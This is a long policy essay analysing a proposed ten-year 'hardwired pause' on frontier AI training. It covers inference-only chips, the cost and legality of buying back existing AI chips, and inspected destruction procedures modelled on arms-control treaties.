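An October 2026 proposal would restart the replacement cycle with chips that can run models but not train new ones. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions set it out in a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Three of them, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe the plan in Mint, and Fithian and Holliday explain it further in a Nautilus interview.

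Governments would stop factories from making training-capable chips and let them make inference-only chips instead. Meanwhile, governments would register and monitor the existing chips, then phase them out once factories were making enough inference-only chips. Users would keep their AI services throughout, but the hardware behind those services would gradually become unable to train models.

The plan relies on the small number of companies that can supply an advanced chip factory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML buys the mirrors for them from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so they are hard to move in secret. Fithian says China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own but still needs foreign components.

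The ten-year plan requires both the United States and China to take part. It assumes that each wants to pause if it can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian thinks other countries could slow down a superpower that refused, but imposing a pause on it would be much harder than reaching an agreement.

Model-specific chips have had limited commercial appeal because developers replace their models so often. The Mint paper points out that a pause would make these chips more attractive. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) similarly predicts a market for chips with built-in weights once training stabilizes. A pause would therefore help create demand for the chips it depends on.

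If these chips were much cheaper to run, owners of old chips would earn less from inference and have less reason to resist retirement, which could reduce the compensation governments had to pay. A violator would still value the old chips for training, so collecting them would remain essential.

### What makes a chip unsuitable for training

Holliday describes an inference-only chip as one that restricts certain operations needed for training. It's hard to separate training from inference on a programmable chip. During inference, data pass through the model in one direction. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. Both passes consist mainly of the same multiplications and additions, so a chip that is fast at one is usually capable of the other.

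The distinction between inference chips and training chips is blurred. Google designed its first TPU for inference and announced it in 2016. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the second version, deployed a year later, was a training system. The paper calls the sixth version, Trillium, inference-focused, yet Google used it to train Gemini 2.0. A survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), recommends TPUs and Amazon's Trainium for large-scale inference but also lists them as an option for frontier training.

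A designer can instead leave out the spare memory and fast outside links that training needs. Such a chip would be much less useful for training, even if it could run any program.

Designers can restrict a chip further by building one model architecture, the sequence of calculations a model performs, into its circuits. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip of this kind that lets the owner load the weights. It could not run the backward calculation unless its designers had included it. But it would run any model of the right shape, including one that a violator had trained elsewhere.

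Chips that can load new weights can also be used for training, though slowly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi and colleagues made small random changes to a model's weights, ran the model to see whether its answers improved, and adjusted the weights accordingly. This method needs no backward pass. It worked for adapting finished models, but training a frontier model from scratch this way would be extremely inefficient.

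The strictest design builds the weights into the chip as well. The Toronto company Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article from early 2026, reports that the company's HC1 chip permanently stores the weights in its circuits and needs neither expensive external memory nor liquid cooling. A card with one chip draws about 200 watts. Taalas claims the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared.

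The HC1 can't update its built-in weights, but it accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. An adapter could teach the model a company's terminology, but it could also undo the model's safety training, so a chip for a hardwired pause would have to reject adapters that inspectors had not approved.

Building in the weights would also limit reinforcement learning, because the chip would keep running the original model instead of an updated one. The chip's output could still serve as training data or help with research, so limits on these uses would still be needed.

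Chinese researchers are working on the same idea. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), co-written by staff of the chip company Cambricon, proposes a language-model chip with built-in weights. China might therefore be able to design its own inference-only chips rather than depend on American ones.

### How many new chips it would take

The accounts in Mint and Nautilus give no production targets, but the retirement table allows a rough estimate. To keep services running at the same level, factories would have to replace whatever inference capacity governments retired.

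Taalas's 74-fold speed advantage is for a single user, but an Nvidia chip serves many users at once, so the figure overstates how many Nvidia chips an HC1 could replace. If an H100 runs at 10% of its rated speed during inference, it can generate about 6,250 tokens per second with a model of this size. An HC1 that produced 17,000 tokens per second in total would then replace 2.7 H100s. That ratio is close to Taalas's claimed cost advantage, which is 0.75 cents per million tokens compared with about two cents on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

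Replacing the first year's 6.7 million H100-equivalents would take about 2.5 million chips like the HC1 at g = 1.5, or 4.9 million at g = 3. Around 60 chips of the HC1's size fit on a standard silicon wafer, so 4.9 million would need about 80,000 wafers, not counting defects. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the HC1, can process more than 16 million wafers a year for all its customers. Factory capacity would therefore not prevent the replacement if an 8-billion-parameter model met users' needs.

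At the HC1's density, one copy of a frontier model with a trillion parameters would take 125 chips of the same size working together. Many large models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token, but the chips would have to hold all of them. *Hardwired* describes linking several chips to run a frontier model as a far harder engineering problem than the HC1. The HC1's compressed weights already make its answers worse, and Taalas planned to improve their quality with a second version in late 2026 or early 2027.

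Development could also take longer than production. Taalas says it can ship cards two months after receiving a new model's weights, because it changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers of wiring. That schedule applies only when the rest of the chip already exists. A new design for a much larger model would probably take two years or more, and the old chips would have to stay in service until then.

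Ending frontier training would give governments some time. In Gan's baseline, a frontier developer spends half of its computing on capability research. If the same share applied to the whole stock, governments could retire 10 million H100-equivalents before users lost any service. Retiring them would take about 20 months at g = 1.5. The real share is probably lower, because many owners do not develop frontier models, but retirement could still begin before the first inference-only chips arrived.

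### Objections to the plan

Inspectors would have more to check under a hardwired pause than under a complete halt to AI chip production. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that monitoring a few key suppliers would be enough to enforce a halt, and that inspectors could confirm that the remaining factories made only ordinary chips. Under a hardwired pause, factories would keep making AI chips, so inspectors would have to tell approved designs from forbidden ones. They could compare the masks, the templates that factories use to print each layer, with an approved design and count the finished wafers. This seems feasible in a few factories, but it would reveal valuable trade secrets.

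Continued production would also keep engineers and equipment ready to make training chips again, so a government that left the agreement could resume making them sooner than if it had closed its factories. This danger is smaller than the danger from existing chips, because making a large number of new ones would still take months.

Mint warns that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Competitors could not train a better model, and customers would own hardware that ran only one company's product. China would be unlikely to accept an approved list of American models, and the US would have the same objection to a Chinese list.

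Once an approved model's weights were built into millions of chips, its developer could not correct them. If someone then found a way to make the model help with cyberattacks, an adapter or an outside filter might fix part of the problem. Building in only models that had been in public use for some time would be safer, even if this gave users older technology.

Buyers might also be able to copy the model. Engineers have used microscopes to recover data from similar permanent memory in older chips. Recovering hundreds of billions of weights would be far more difficult, but a government could afford to try. If it succeeded, it could continue training the model on hidden chips. Chips containing a closed frontier model would therefore need nearly as much protection as its weight files.

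### Whether it could last ten years

Even a perfect phase-out would leave the chips that governments never found. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about Koopmanschap and Barten's study, concludes that enforcement seems possible as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or a higher number if owners actively hide their chips. At the start of a pause, a violator would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents to repeat Grok 4's run in a year. The table shows how quickly that number would fall.

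| g | Falls to 10,000 chips after | Falls to a single chip after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15 years | 111 years |
| 1.2 | 8 years | 58 years |
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 26 years |
| 3 | 15 months | 10 years |
| 6 | 9 months | 6 years |
| 60 | 4 months | 2.6 years |

Mint acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on g, the rate at which training becomes more efficient. To keep the requirement above 10,000 chips for the full ten years, g would have to stay below about 1.15. That is lower than even the small-scale estimate of 1.5, so keeping g that low would probably take strict limits on research as well as on chips.

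The outlook is better if a dangerous model requires a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's. A violator would then need 400,000 chips at the start, and g could be as high as 1.45. At g = 1.5, the requirement would stay above 10,000 chips for about nine years.

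## Buying chips back from their owners

Owners are more likely to give up their chips quickly if someone pays for them. No published proposal appears to describe an AI chip buyback in detail, so a design has to draw on rough arithmetic, property law, and governments' experience of buying back guns, cars, fishing boats and uranium.

The closest thing to a plan is one paragraph in an appendix to the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips and put them in monitored facilities, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips there. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere. The appendix rates these programs as very useful for gathering clusters of 16 or 100 H100s within a country and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. It gives no budget for retiring millions of chips, since most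 of the chips in these programs would keep running.

The AI researcher David Krueger goes further and calls for dismantling the whole chip supply chain on his blog, The Real Artificial Intelligence. He mentions buying out the companies involved and paying people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up". As a cheaper alternative for universities and start-ups, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tax breaks for moving their chips into large data centers, or shared computing so cheap that they don't need their own chips.

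### What 20 million chips would cost

Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would cost $625 billion. This is probably too high, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent.

Chips also lose value with age. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a higher price for an H100, $40,000, but says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. A stock of chips that grows 2.6-fold a year has an average age of about one year, so the table shows MIRI's price adjusted for one year of ageing in two ways.

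| Basis for the price | Per H100-equivalent | Cost of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| New H100, higher price | $40,000 | $800 billion |
| New H100, MIRI's price | $31,000 | $625 billion |
| MIRI's price after one year of a six-year write-off | $26,000 | $520 billion |
| MIRI's price after a 30% fall | $22,000 | $440 billion |
| Servers in the Supermicro case | $18,000 | $355 billion |

The write-off row uses companies' own accounting method, which is disputed. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry expects large technology companies to understate the depreciation of their chips by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro considers such fears overstated. If Burry is right, a government that paid the value in a company's accounts would overpay.

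If g = 1.5, governments would have to retire 6.7 million H100-equivalents in the first year, which would cost about $147 billion at $22,000 each. If g = 3, the first year would cost $293 billion. According to the Carnegie Endowment, America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion in a single year on building computing clusters, more than either figure. A pause would make much of this spending unnecessary, so governments could reasonably ask the industry to pay part of the buyback cost through a levy.

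Waiting makes a buyback more expensive. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year while the price falls by 30%, the total cost rises by about 80%. Buying 50 million H100-equivalents at $22,000 each would cost $1.1 trillion.

### How a pause would change the price

Owners would also want compensation for the income they lose. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the rent of a GB300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, at about $4 an hour on a six-year contract. If a GB300 equals 2.5 H100s, that is $14,000 a year per H100-equivalent, or $280 billion a year for the whole stock, before subtracting electricity and other costs. But a chip's price already reflects the income that buyers expect from it, so a government that paid for both the chip and its future rent would pay for that income twice.

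The date of the valuation could matter as much as the method. In December 2025, Princeton CITP argued that most potential buyers of used chips were the same companies that had too many to sell, so a large sale would attract few buyers. Nishball and colleagues report that by July 2026 some cloud companies with chips available for a year could demand the full rent in advance. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells price data to lenders, but a shortage this large would be hard to invent.

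A pause would probably lower chip prices at first, because AI developers would no longer need chips for frontier training and would release them to other users. Prices would then rise if factories stopped making training-capable chips while demand for inference kept growing, and the buyback would make chips scarcer still.

Suppose users spend the same total amount on computing however scarce it becomes. The value of the whole stock then stays constant, and halving the number of chips doubles the price of each. Buying them gradually at the market price would cost:

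total cost = value of the stock × ln(starting stock ÷ final stock)

Buying the first third of a stock worth $440 billion would cost $178 billion instead of $147 billion. Reducing the stock from 20 million chips to 100,000 would cost $2.3 trillion, more than five times the initial value of the whole stock. Inference-only chips would keep prices from rising that far if they arrived in time. It would be safer to fix the prices for later years before the pause begins, so that governments do not pay for a shortage they created.

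### What the law requires

Under the Fifth Amendment, the American government can take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Scher and colleagues mention such takings as a possible legal route for consolidating chips, and they would work for retiring chips too. The president would need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without it.

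Just compensation normally means the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and it excludes lost profits. The courts have also refused to let owners profit from shortages caused by the government. In 1949, the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned during the Second World War could not claim the rise in price caused by the government's own demand for ships. A year later, it accepted a wartime price ceiling as just compensation for requisitioned pepper. A price list fixed before a pause would therefore have some legal support.

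Owners would make the same argument in reverse if a pause lowered the value of their chips. When the government buys land, federal law requires officials to ignore any rise or fall in value that the project caused before the purchase. A law on chips would have to specify whether the same rule applied.

Congress might try to avoid paying by banning possession of training-capable chips. In 2018 the government ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy or surrender them without payment. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, although the Supreme Court later struck down the ban for other reasons. But in 2015 the Supreme Court had ruled that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. Owners of chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars would sue over an unpaid ban, with years of income at stake. Compulsory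 purchase is faster because the government can take the chips first and let the courts settle the price later.

China's constitution also allows the state to take private property in the public interest with compensation, and its Civil Code calls for fair and reasonable payment. But Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so an owner would have much less chance of overturning a low price. The government could also order state-owned companies, such as the big telephone operators, to give up their chips.

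Without compensation, owners of AI chips would have an incentive to move or hide them, as cryptocurrency miners did in China. When China banned mining in 2021, apparently without any general compensation, many owners shipped their machines abroad. University of Cambridge figures show China's share of Bitcoin mining falling to zero that summer and returning to about a fifth by September, probably because miners were operating in secret.

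Buying back chips would cost the United States far more than it would cost China. At $22,000 each, the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States would cost $308 billion. The 1.12 million on record for China would cost $25 billion, or about $40 billion with the median estimate of smuggled chips included. American taxpayers might object, though most of the money would go to American companies.

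### Loans, leases and guarantees

The company that runs a chip may have borrowed most of the money to buy it. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders typically finance 70–80% of a chip's value and want the loan backed by a five-year contract with a large technology company, which has to pay for the full five years even if it stops using the chips. Nishball and colleagues expect AI-related debt, including loans for buildings, to pass $7 trillion by 2029.

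These loans make a fair price harder to set. Suppose a company borrows 75% of the price of a $31,000 chip at 5.9% interest and repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments. After two years it still owes about $15,000. If the chip has lost 30% of its value each year, it is also worth about $15,000. A buyback at the market price would repay the lender and leave the owner with almost nothing. At a lower price, the lender would lose money too, and a buyback of millions of chips could cause many such losses at once.

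When the government takes property, American law protects lenders better than customers. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate suppliers when it took unfinished boats that secured their unpaid bills. But in 1923 the Court had denied compensation to a company that lost a profitable contract when the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output. An AI developer with a five-year contract to rent chips might therefore get nothing for losing it, although the chips' owner would be paid.

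The owner of a leased chip may be an investment fund that has never operated a data center. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes a $500 billion arrangement under which companies could lease Nvidia's chips, with money from investors such as Apollo, KKR and BlackRock. A register for a buyback would therefore need to name everyone with a financial claim on each chip.

Nvidia has also promised some cloud companies that it will buy their computing time at agreed prices for six years if they cannot find better-paying customers. The first two deals in what appears to be this program cover up to 210,000 chips, according to TNW (2026). The same article cites a report from unnamed sources that Nvidia has paused the program. Legislators would have to decide whether Nvidia still owed anything for chips that the government had bought.

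### A ban with a price list: Australia's guns

Australia's gun buyback is the best-known example of compulsory purchase at fixed prices. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the federal and state governments banned pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Owners had 12 months to hand them in for a price based on model and condition. The government collected about 640,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the estimated total, and paid about A$500 each. A small one-year increase in the national health levy covered the cost.

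Researchers disagree about how many lives Australia's gun buyback saved, partly because gun deaths were already falling. Leigh and Neill (2010) compared states and estimated that the buyback cut firearm suicides by almost 80%. Baker and McPhedran (2007) found no clear effect on firearm homicides. Collecting the guns worked well because the ban named the types that mattered and owners could not legally keep them.

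Voluntary gun buybacks in American cities have done much worse. The US National Research Council concluded in 2004 that people mostly surrendered broken guns or ones they had little use for, which criminals were unlikely to use. If a voluntary buyback paid the same price for every AI chip, owners would likewise hand in their old A100s first, although each has only about a third of an H100's computing power. Governments should therefore pay by computing power and require owners to surrender specified models by set dates.

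### Trade-ins: Cash for Clunkers

In 2009 the American government offered drivers $3,500 or $4,500 to trade in an old car for a more efficient new one. Dealers had to destroy the old engine by running it with a solution that hardened inside. The first $1 billion lasted about a week, and Congress added $2 billion. In less than two months, the program replaced about 680,000 cars that averaged 15.8 miles per gallon with ones that averaged 24.9.

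Mian and Sufi (2012) studied the 2009 US Cash for Clunkers program, which subsidized new cars for people who traded in old ones, by comparing cities with many eligible cars to cities with few. They estimated that the program caused about 370,000 extra sales in July and August 2009, nearly all of which would otherwise have happened within the next several months. The other 310,000 or so buyers in the program would have bought a car during those two months anyway. A chip buyback could similarly waste money on chips that their owners were about to scrap.

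Cash for Clunkers was meant to fund new car purchases. A chip buyback would defeat its purpose if owners spent the money on new training-capable chips. If prices had fallen by 30%, an owner who received $22,000 for a year-old H100 could replace all of its computing power. Governments would have to stop production of training-capable chips before they started paying, or pay with vouchers restricted to inference-only chips.

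Vouchers would suit cloud companies, which could keep their customers and reuse their buildings. But owners might have to wait years for inference-only chips that can run frontier models. To make up for this, a buyback program could give early sellers larger vouchers and access to permitted computing in other data centers while they wait.

### Auctions: fishing boats

When a fishery has too many boats for its fish stocks, governments sometimes pay owners to leave. They often use auctions, in which each owner names a price and the government accepts the lowest offers. In New England in the 1990s, the US government spent about $24 million on 79 boats and compared each owner's price with the boat's past earnings.

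In a fishing-boat buyback auction, the owners who earn least from their boats usually sell first. That keeps the cost down but leaves the most productive boats at sea. Owners of idle boats may also start fishing again. The US General Accounting Office found in 2000 that this had undone much of the cut in fishing capacity in New England. In a chip auction, governments would have to stop owners who sell running chips from switching on others they had kept in storage.

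Buybacks also lose some of their effect more slowly, as the remaining boats get better equipment. Australia's northern prawn fishery shrank from almost 300 boats in the early 1980s to about 130 in 1993, through buybacks and finally a compulsory cut. Meanwhile, the remaining boats were installing satellite navigation. Robins, Wang and Die (1998) found that satellite navigation and electronic plotters together made a boat about 12% more effective after three years of use. Across many fisheries, Palomares and Pauly (2019) estimated that new technology made boats about 2–4% more effective each year.

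Better training methods would erode a cut in chips far more quickly than better technology erodes a cut in fishing boats. If each boat's fishing power grows 3% a year, a fleet that has lost 10% of its boats regains its old fishing power in about three and a half years. The same cut in chips would last three months if algorithmic efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year (g = 1.5) and five weeks if it tripled each year (g = 3). A single auction would therefore achieve very little. Governments would need a fund for repeated purchases, with a target adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.

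Announcing generous prices for chips could also encourage companies to buy more before a pause. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) showed that owners who expect the government to buy surplus fishing boats have a reason to build too many. The government could remove this incentive by paying only for chips that companies had received by a set date before the announcement.

### Buying from another government: Russian uranium

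In 1993 the United States agreed to buy fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted the uranium before shipping it, and American monitors visited the plants to verify this. An American company, USEC, paid for the enrichment work in the fuel and sold the fuel to power plants, where it provided about a tenth of American electricity. Disputes over payment delayed some deliveries in the 1990s, but the last shipment arrived on schedule in 2013.

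The governments originally valued the deal at about $12 billion, or $600,000 per warhead. Sales to power companies covered much of the cost, which helped keep the program going for 20 years. The program removed a large amount of weapons material, but Russia sold only what it considered surplus and kept hundreds of tonnes more.

Russia was also willing to sell because it badly needed money after the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither the United States nor China would give up its AI chips for cash alone, since each would want the other to reduce its stock too. Buying from other governments seems more realistic. If about 3.6 million H100-equivalents are outside the two countries, buying them at $22,000 each would cost up to $79 billion, although American companies already own some of them.

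Part of the payment could be access to AI services. Scher and colleagues call access to permitted AI infrastructure a natural incentive for countries to join an agreement. A country that sold its chips could receive a guaranteed amount of inference each year, much as the United States received fuel from the Russian warheads. It would probably want a legal guarantee that the host country could not cut off its access in a dispute. The buyer should pay after each verified delivery, so that a government cannot take the full amount and then keep its best chips.

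### Matching the method to the owner

No single method would work for every owner. An auction needs many competing sellers, but five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, and they could demand high prices if governments could not force a sale. Small owners are more numerous and have more varied reasons to sell, so an auction among them could save money.

| Owner | Method | Payment |
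|---|---|---|
| Large technology and cloud companies | Compulsory purchase in stages | A fixed price, or a voucher for inference-only chips |
| Universities and small companies | Auction, with compulsory purchase as a fallback | Their bid up to a maximum, or time on shared computers |
| People with unregistered chips | Voluntary sale with an amnesty | More than the fixed price, for a limited time |
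| Governments outside the agreement | Negotiated purchase | Cash and guaranteed access to AI services |

Krueger's large mark-up makes most sense for unregistered chips. If a census missed 300,000 H100-equivalents, paying double for them would cost about $13 billion, or 3% of the $440 billion for the whole stock. That would be good value, because those are the chips that could complete a forbidden training run unmonitored.

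The higher price would also tempt owners to hide registered chips and sell them later as missing ones. To prevent this, governments could pay it only for chips whose serial numbers were already missing from the register before they announced the offer. They would also need proof that each chip they bought had been destroyed. The mark-up would do little to persuade a government that had hidden its chips deliberately, since the chance to train a forbidden model could be worth far more to it than $44,000 a chip.

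## Sealing, disabling and destroying chips under inspection

After a government has bought a chip or ordered it out of use, the other parties need to see what happens to it. The owner could switch it off, put it in a warehouse, damage part of it or shred it, and each option is usually harder to reverse than the one before. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a paragraph on destruction but leaves the methods to an unwritten annex.

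### From a seal to a shredder

The times and costs below are rough estimates because no public test has measured how long it takes to restore a sealed or disabled AI cluster.

| Option | Time to restore | Main cost per H100-equivalent | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off and sealed in place | Hours to a few days | Up to $14,000 a year in lost rent | Unbroken seals and no power use |
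| Removed and stored | Weeks if the old hall is ready, about four months if not | Lost rent, plus perhaps $50 a year for storage | Serial numbers at packing, sealed crates, regular recounts |
| Links or memory physically disabled | Weeks to months for a large batch | Part of the rent, plus about an hour of skilled work | The damage itself, then a failed link or memory test |
| Shredded | Never | The price of the chip, about $22,000 | Every step from the rack to the fragments |

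A seal is usually a loop of wire or optical fibre that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace, though it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. Sealing every eight-chip server in a stock of 20 million chips would take 2.5 million seals, so inspectors would have to seal the doors and power switches of whole halls instead. They would also need electronic seals that report a break immediately, since a million chips could repeat Grok 4's training run between monthly visits.

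A stronger version would add the self-destructing enclosures proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A violator would then have to defeat the enclosure as well as break the seal. But fitting enclosures to millions of chips would be a large project, and an accident could destroy an honest owner's property.

The rent lost by sealing a chip could exceed the chip's price after about 19 months. Sealing therefore makes most sense for a short pause, or as a temporary measure until better monitoring is available or the chips are destroyed.

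Storing chips adds to the time needed to restart them, especially if they are kept far from their cables and the owner has put their old data hall to another use. But stored equipment remains usable, as Iran's centrifuges did after the 2015 nuclear deal broke down.

Disabling could permanently reduce a chip's value for training while leaving some of its value for inference. An H100 without links to other chips could still run a model with about 30 billion parameters. Nvidia has sold versions of its chips with slower links in China, which shows that a manufacturer can build in such a limit. It is less clear whether anyone could impose an equally permanent limit on chips already in use. A software limit would be much easier to reverse than putting chips in storage and, like other locks, could fail on many chips at once.

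Technicians could instead drill out the contacts that carry data between chips, but a skilled workshop might move the processor to an undamaged board. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's restricted chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. If twelve companies worked at that rate, they could restore 40,000 chips in about seven months. Even without repair, a disabled chip could generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so it should not count as retired.

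### Why owners should not destroy chips alone

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits parties from destroying AI chips without oversight. A government that destroys its chips without oversight cannot prove that it did so, and a government that has hidden some could claim to have destroyed them.

Iraq shows how serious this problem can become. According to the Arms Control Association, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared only part of its arsenal, secretly destroyed much of the rest that summer, and admitted this to UN inspectors in March 1992. The undeclared weapons included two thirds of Iraq's operational missile force, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according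 to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

Iraq said it had not fully documented the destruction. Years later, inspectors still could not account for about 550 munitions filled with mustard gas and some 16,000 empty ones. The nerve agent VX posed a similar problem. Iraq first declared only laboratory research on it, but in 1996 it admitted producing 3.9 tonnes and said it had destroyed it all in 1991. *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the UN's second inspection body for Iraq, describes how inspectors uncovered this.

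In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they claimed it still had such weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the later American search, told the Senate in 2004 that he believed no stocks remained. RFE/RL reported that he could not definitively answer some questions about them. Even with full access to the country, investigators could not work out everything Iraq had destroyed 13 years earlier.

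The missing records were only part of the reason for the distrust, because Iraq had also made incomplete declarations and obstructed inspectors for years. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* cautions that the inspections followed a war and are unlikely to be a model for others. But destroying chips without documentation would cause the same kind of distrust. If a government scrapped 100,000 H100s and could show only a pile of crushed metal, its rivals would have to consider that the chips might be at a hidden site, where they could repeat Grok 4's training run in five months.

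The rule also covers broken chips. If 1% of a stock of 20 million chips failed each year, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of 200,000 annually. Owners could keep broken chips in a sealed container until an inspector collected them.

Some chips will burn in fires or disappear in transport accidents. The INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, covered accidental losses of missiles. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) required a government to report a loss within 48 hours and allowed the other side to inspect the place where it happened. An agreement on chips would also need to limit how many losses a government could report without evidence. Otherwise, a government could easily remove chips from the register by reporting them lost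 in accidents.

### Missiles, bombers and chemical weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An official history on the Federation of American Scientists website puts the Soviet share at 1,846. The United States sent 129 teams to observe the eliminations at eight Soviet sites.

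At each site, inspectors first confirmed the type and number of the missiles. If a crew burned a missile stage, an inspector watched until the fire was out. Crews cut the launchers in places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the halves back together. A representative of each side then signed a record of the destruction.

Under the INF Treaty, a missile's owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance system before the missile reached the elimination site. This protected the most sensitive secrets but left those parts intact. Inspectors could examine the rest of the missile closely. Lajoie recalls in *The INF Treaty* that his American team had complete access to the missile during the preliminary inspection at the first Soviet elimination in 1988.

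START I added an identity check. Inspectors and their hosts read each mobile missile's unique identifier before its destruction, according to the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996). The treaty relied partly on satellites to verify the destruction of bombers. The owner had to finish cutting up each aircraft within 60 days and leave the remains in view for another 90, unless inspectors came to confirm the destruction sooner.

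The US Air Force destroyed 365 B-52 bombers in Arizona to comply with START. Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history* says a crane dropped a 13,000-pound steel blade on each aircraft and cut it into five pieces. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that workers spent about 300 hours preparing each bomber, but the crew finished the cutting in a day. In 2013, under the later New START treaty, workers placed a bomber's severed tail at an angle and at least six feet from the fuselage so that Russian satellites could see the gap, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The final elimination of a B-52G*.

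The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for a large industrial programme. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed at the destruction plants while they operated, and the OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that governments had destroyed all the declared stock. The original deadline was 2007, and much of the delay came from building safe plants for poisonous material and overcoming local opposition. Both should be less of a problem for chips.

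Syria shows the limits of destroying only what a government declares. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Inspectors who supervise the destruction of registered AI chips would similarly learn nothing about chips missing from the register.

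Chips far outnumber the weapons in all of these cases except the chemical stockpile. Each American team in the Soviet Union observed an average of 14 missiles. At that rate, 20 million chips would take 1.4 million visits, so inspectors would have to stay at the destruction sites permanently, as they did for chemical weapons. Chips are also too small to monitor by satellite. An H100's processor is about the size of a large postage stamp, and a thief could carry several complete modules in a suitcase.

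Chips also differ from missiles in the commercial secrets they hold. A company's competitors could learn a lot from an intact chip, particularly one it has never sold to the public, so inspectors might have to test a chip without opening it or taking it away. Shredding the chip finely would protect its design but make it harder to confirm that the fragments came from a genuine chip. Checks before destruction therefore matter more for chips than they did for missiles, whose remains inspectors could recognise.

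### The procedure step by step

A procedure for chips could borrow from all three treaties. Inspectors from both sides would begin at the data center, before anyone unplugged the servers.

1. **Match the serial numbers to the register.** The owner lists every chip in the batch, and inspectors compare the labels with the list. They also read the serial number stored inside each working chip, because labels are easy to swap. Newer Nvidia chips contain a secret key that can confirm their identity electronically.

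2. **Test a random sample.** Inspectors choose chips only after the owner has submitted the list. Each selected chip runs a calculation on random numbers that the inspectors supply, and they check its speed, memory and power use. A weaker chip with a false label would be too slow. Inspectors then seal the batch and travel with it to the destruction site.

3. **Erase the data.** An AI chip's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Model weights and customer records can remain on the server's drives, so the owner removes or erases those, much as the INF Treaty let governments remove guidance systems.

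4. **Destroy the processor and memory.** Workers remove the heavy metal cooling parts and feed the chips into a shredder. Both sides watch the chips enter, and a locked cover stops anyone from taking them out again.

5. **Account for the remains.** Inspectors weigh the material before and after shredding and look for intact pieces. They keep the fragments under seal until both sides accept the result, then send them to a smelter.

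6. **Issue a joint record.** Both sides sign a certificate that lists each serial number, the date, the place and the method. Only then do the chips come off the register and the owner's limit change.

Broken chips need a separate check because they cannot run the test in step 2. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could hand in dead chips under the serial numbers of working ones. The owner would have to declare broken chips in advance, and inspectors could X-ray all of them to confirm that each contained the right processor and memory. Inspectors would investigate any chip that was listed as working but failed its test.

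Weighing alone is not accurate enough. At a site that destroys 10,000 chips a day, a 1% error could hide the removal of 100 chips a day, or 36,500 a year. That is nearly enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. Inspectors would therefore have to count each chip as it entered the shredder and use the weight only as a second check.

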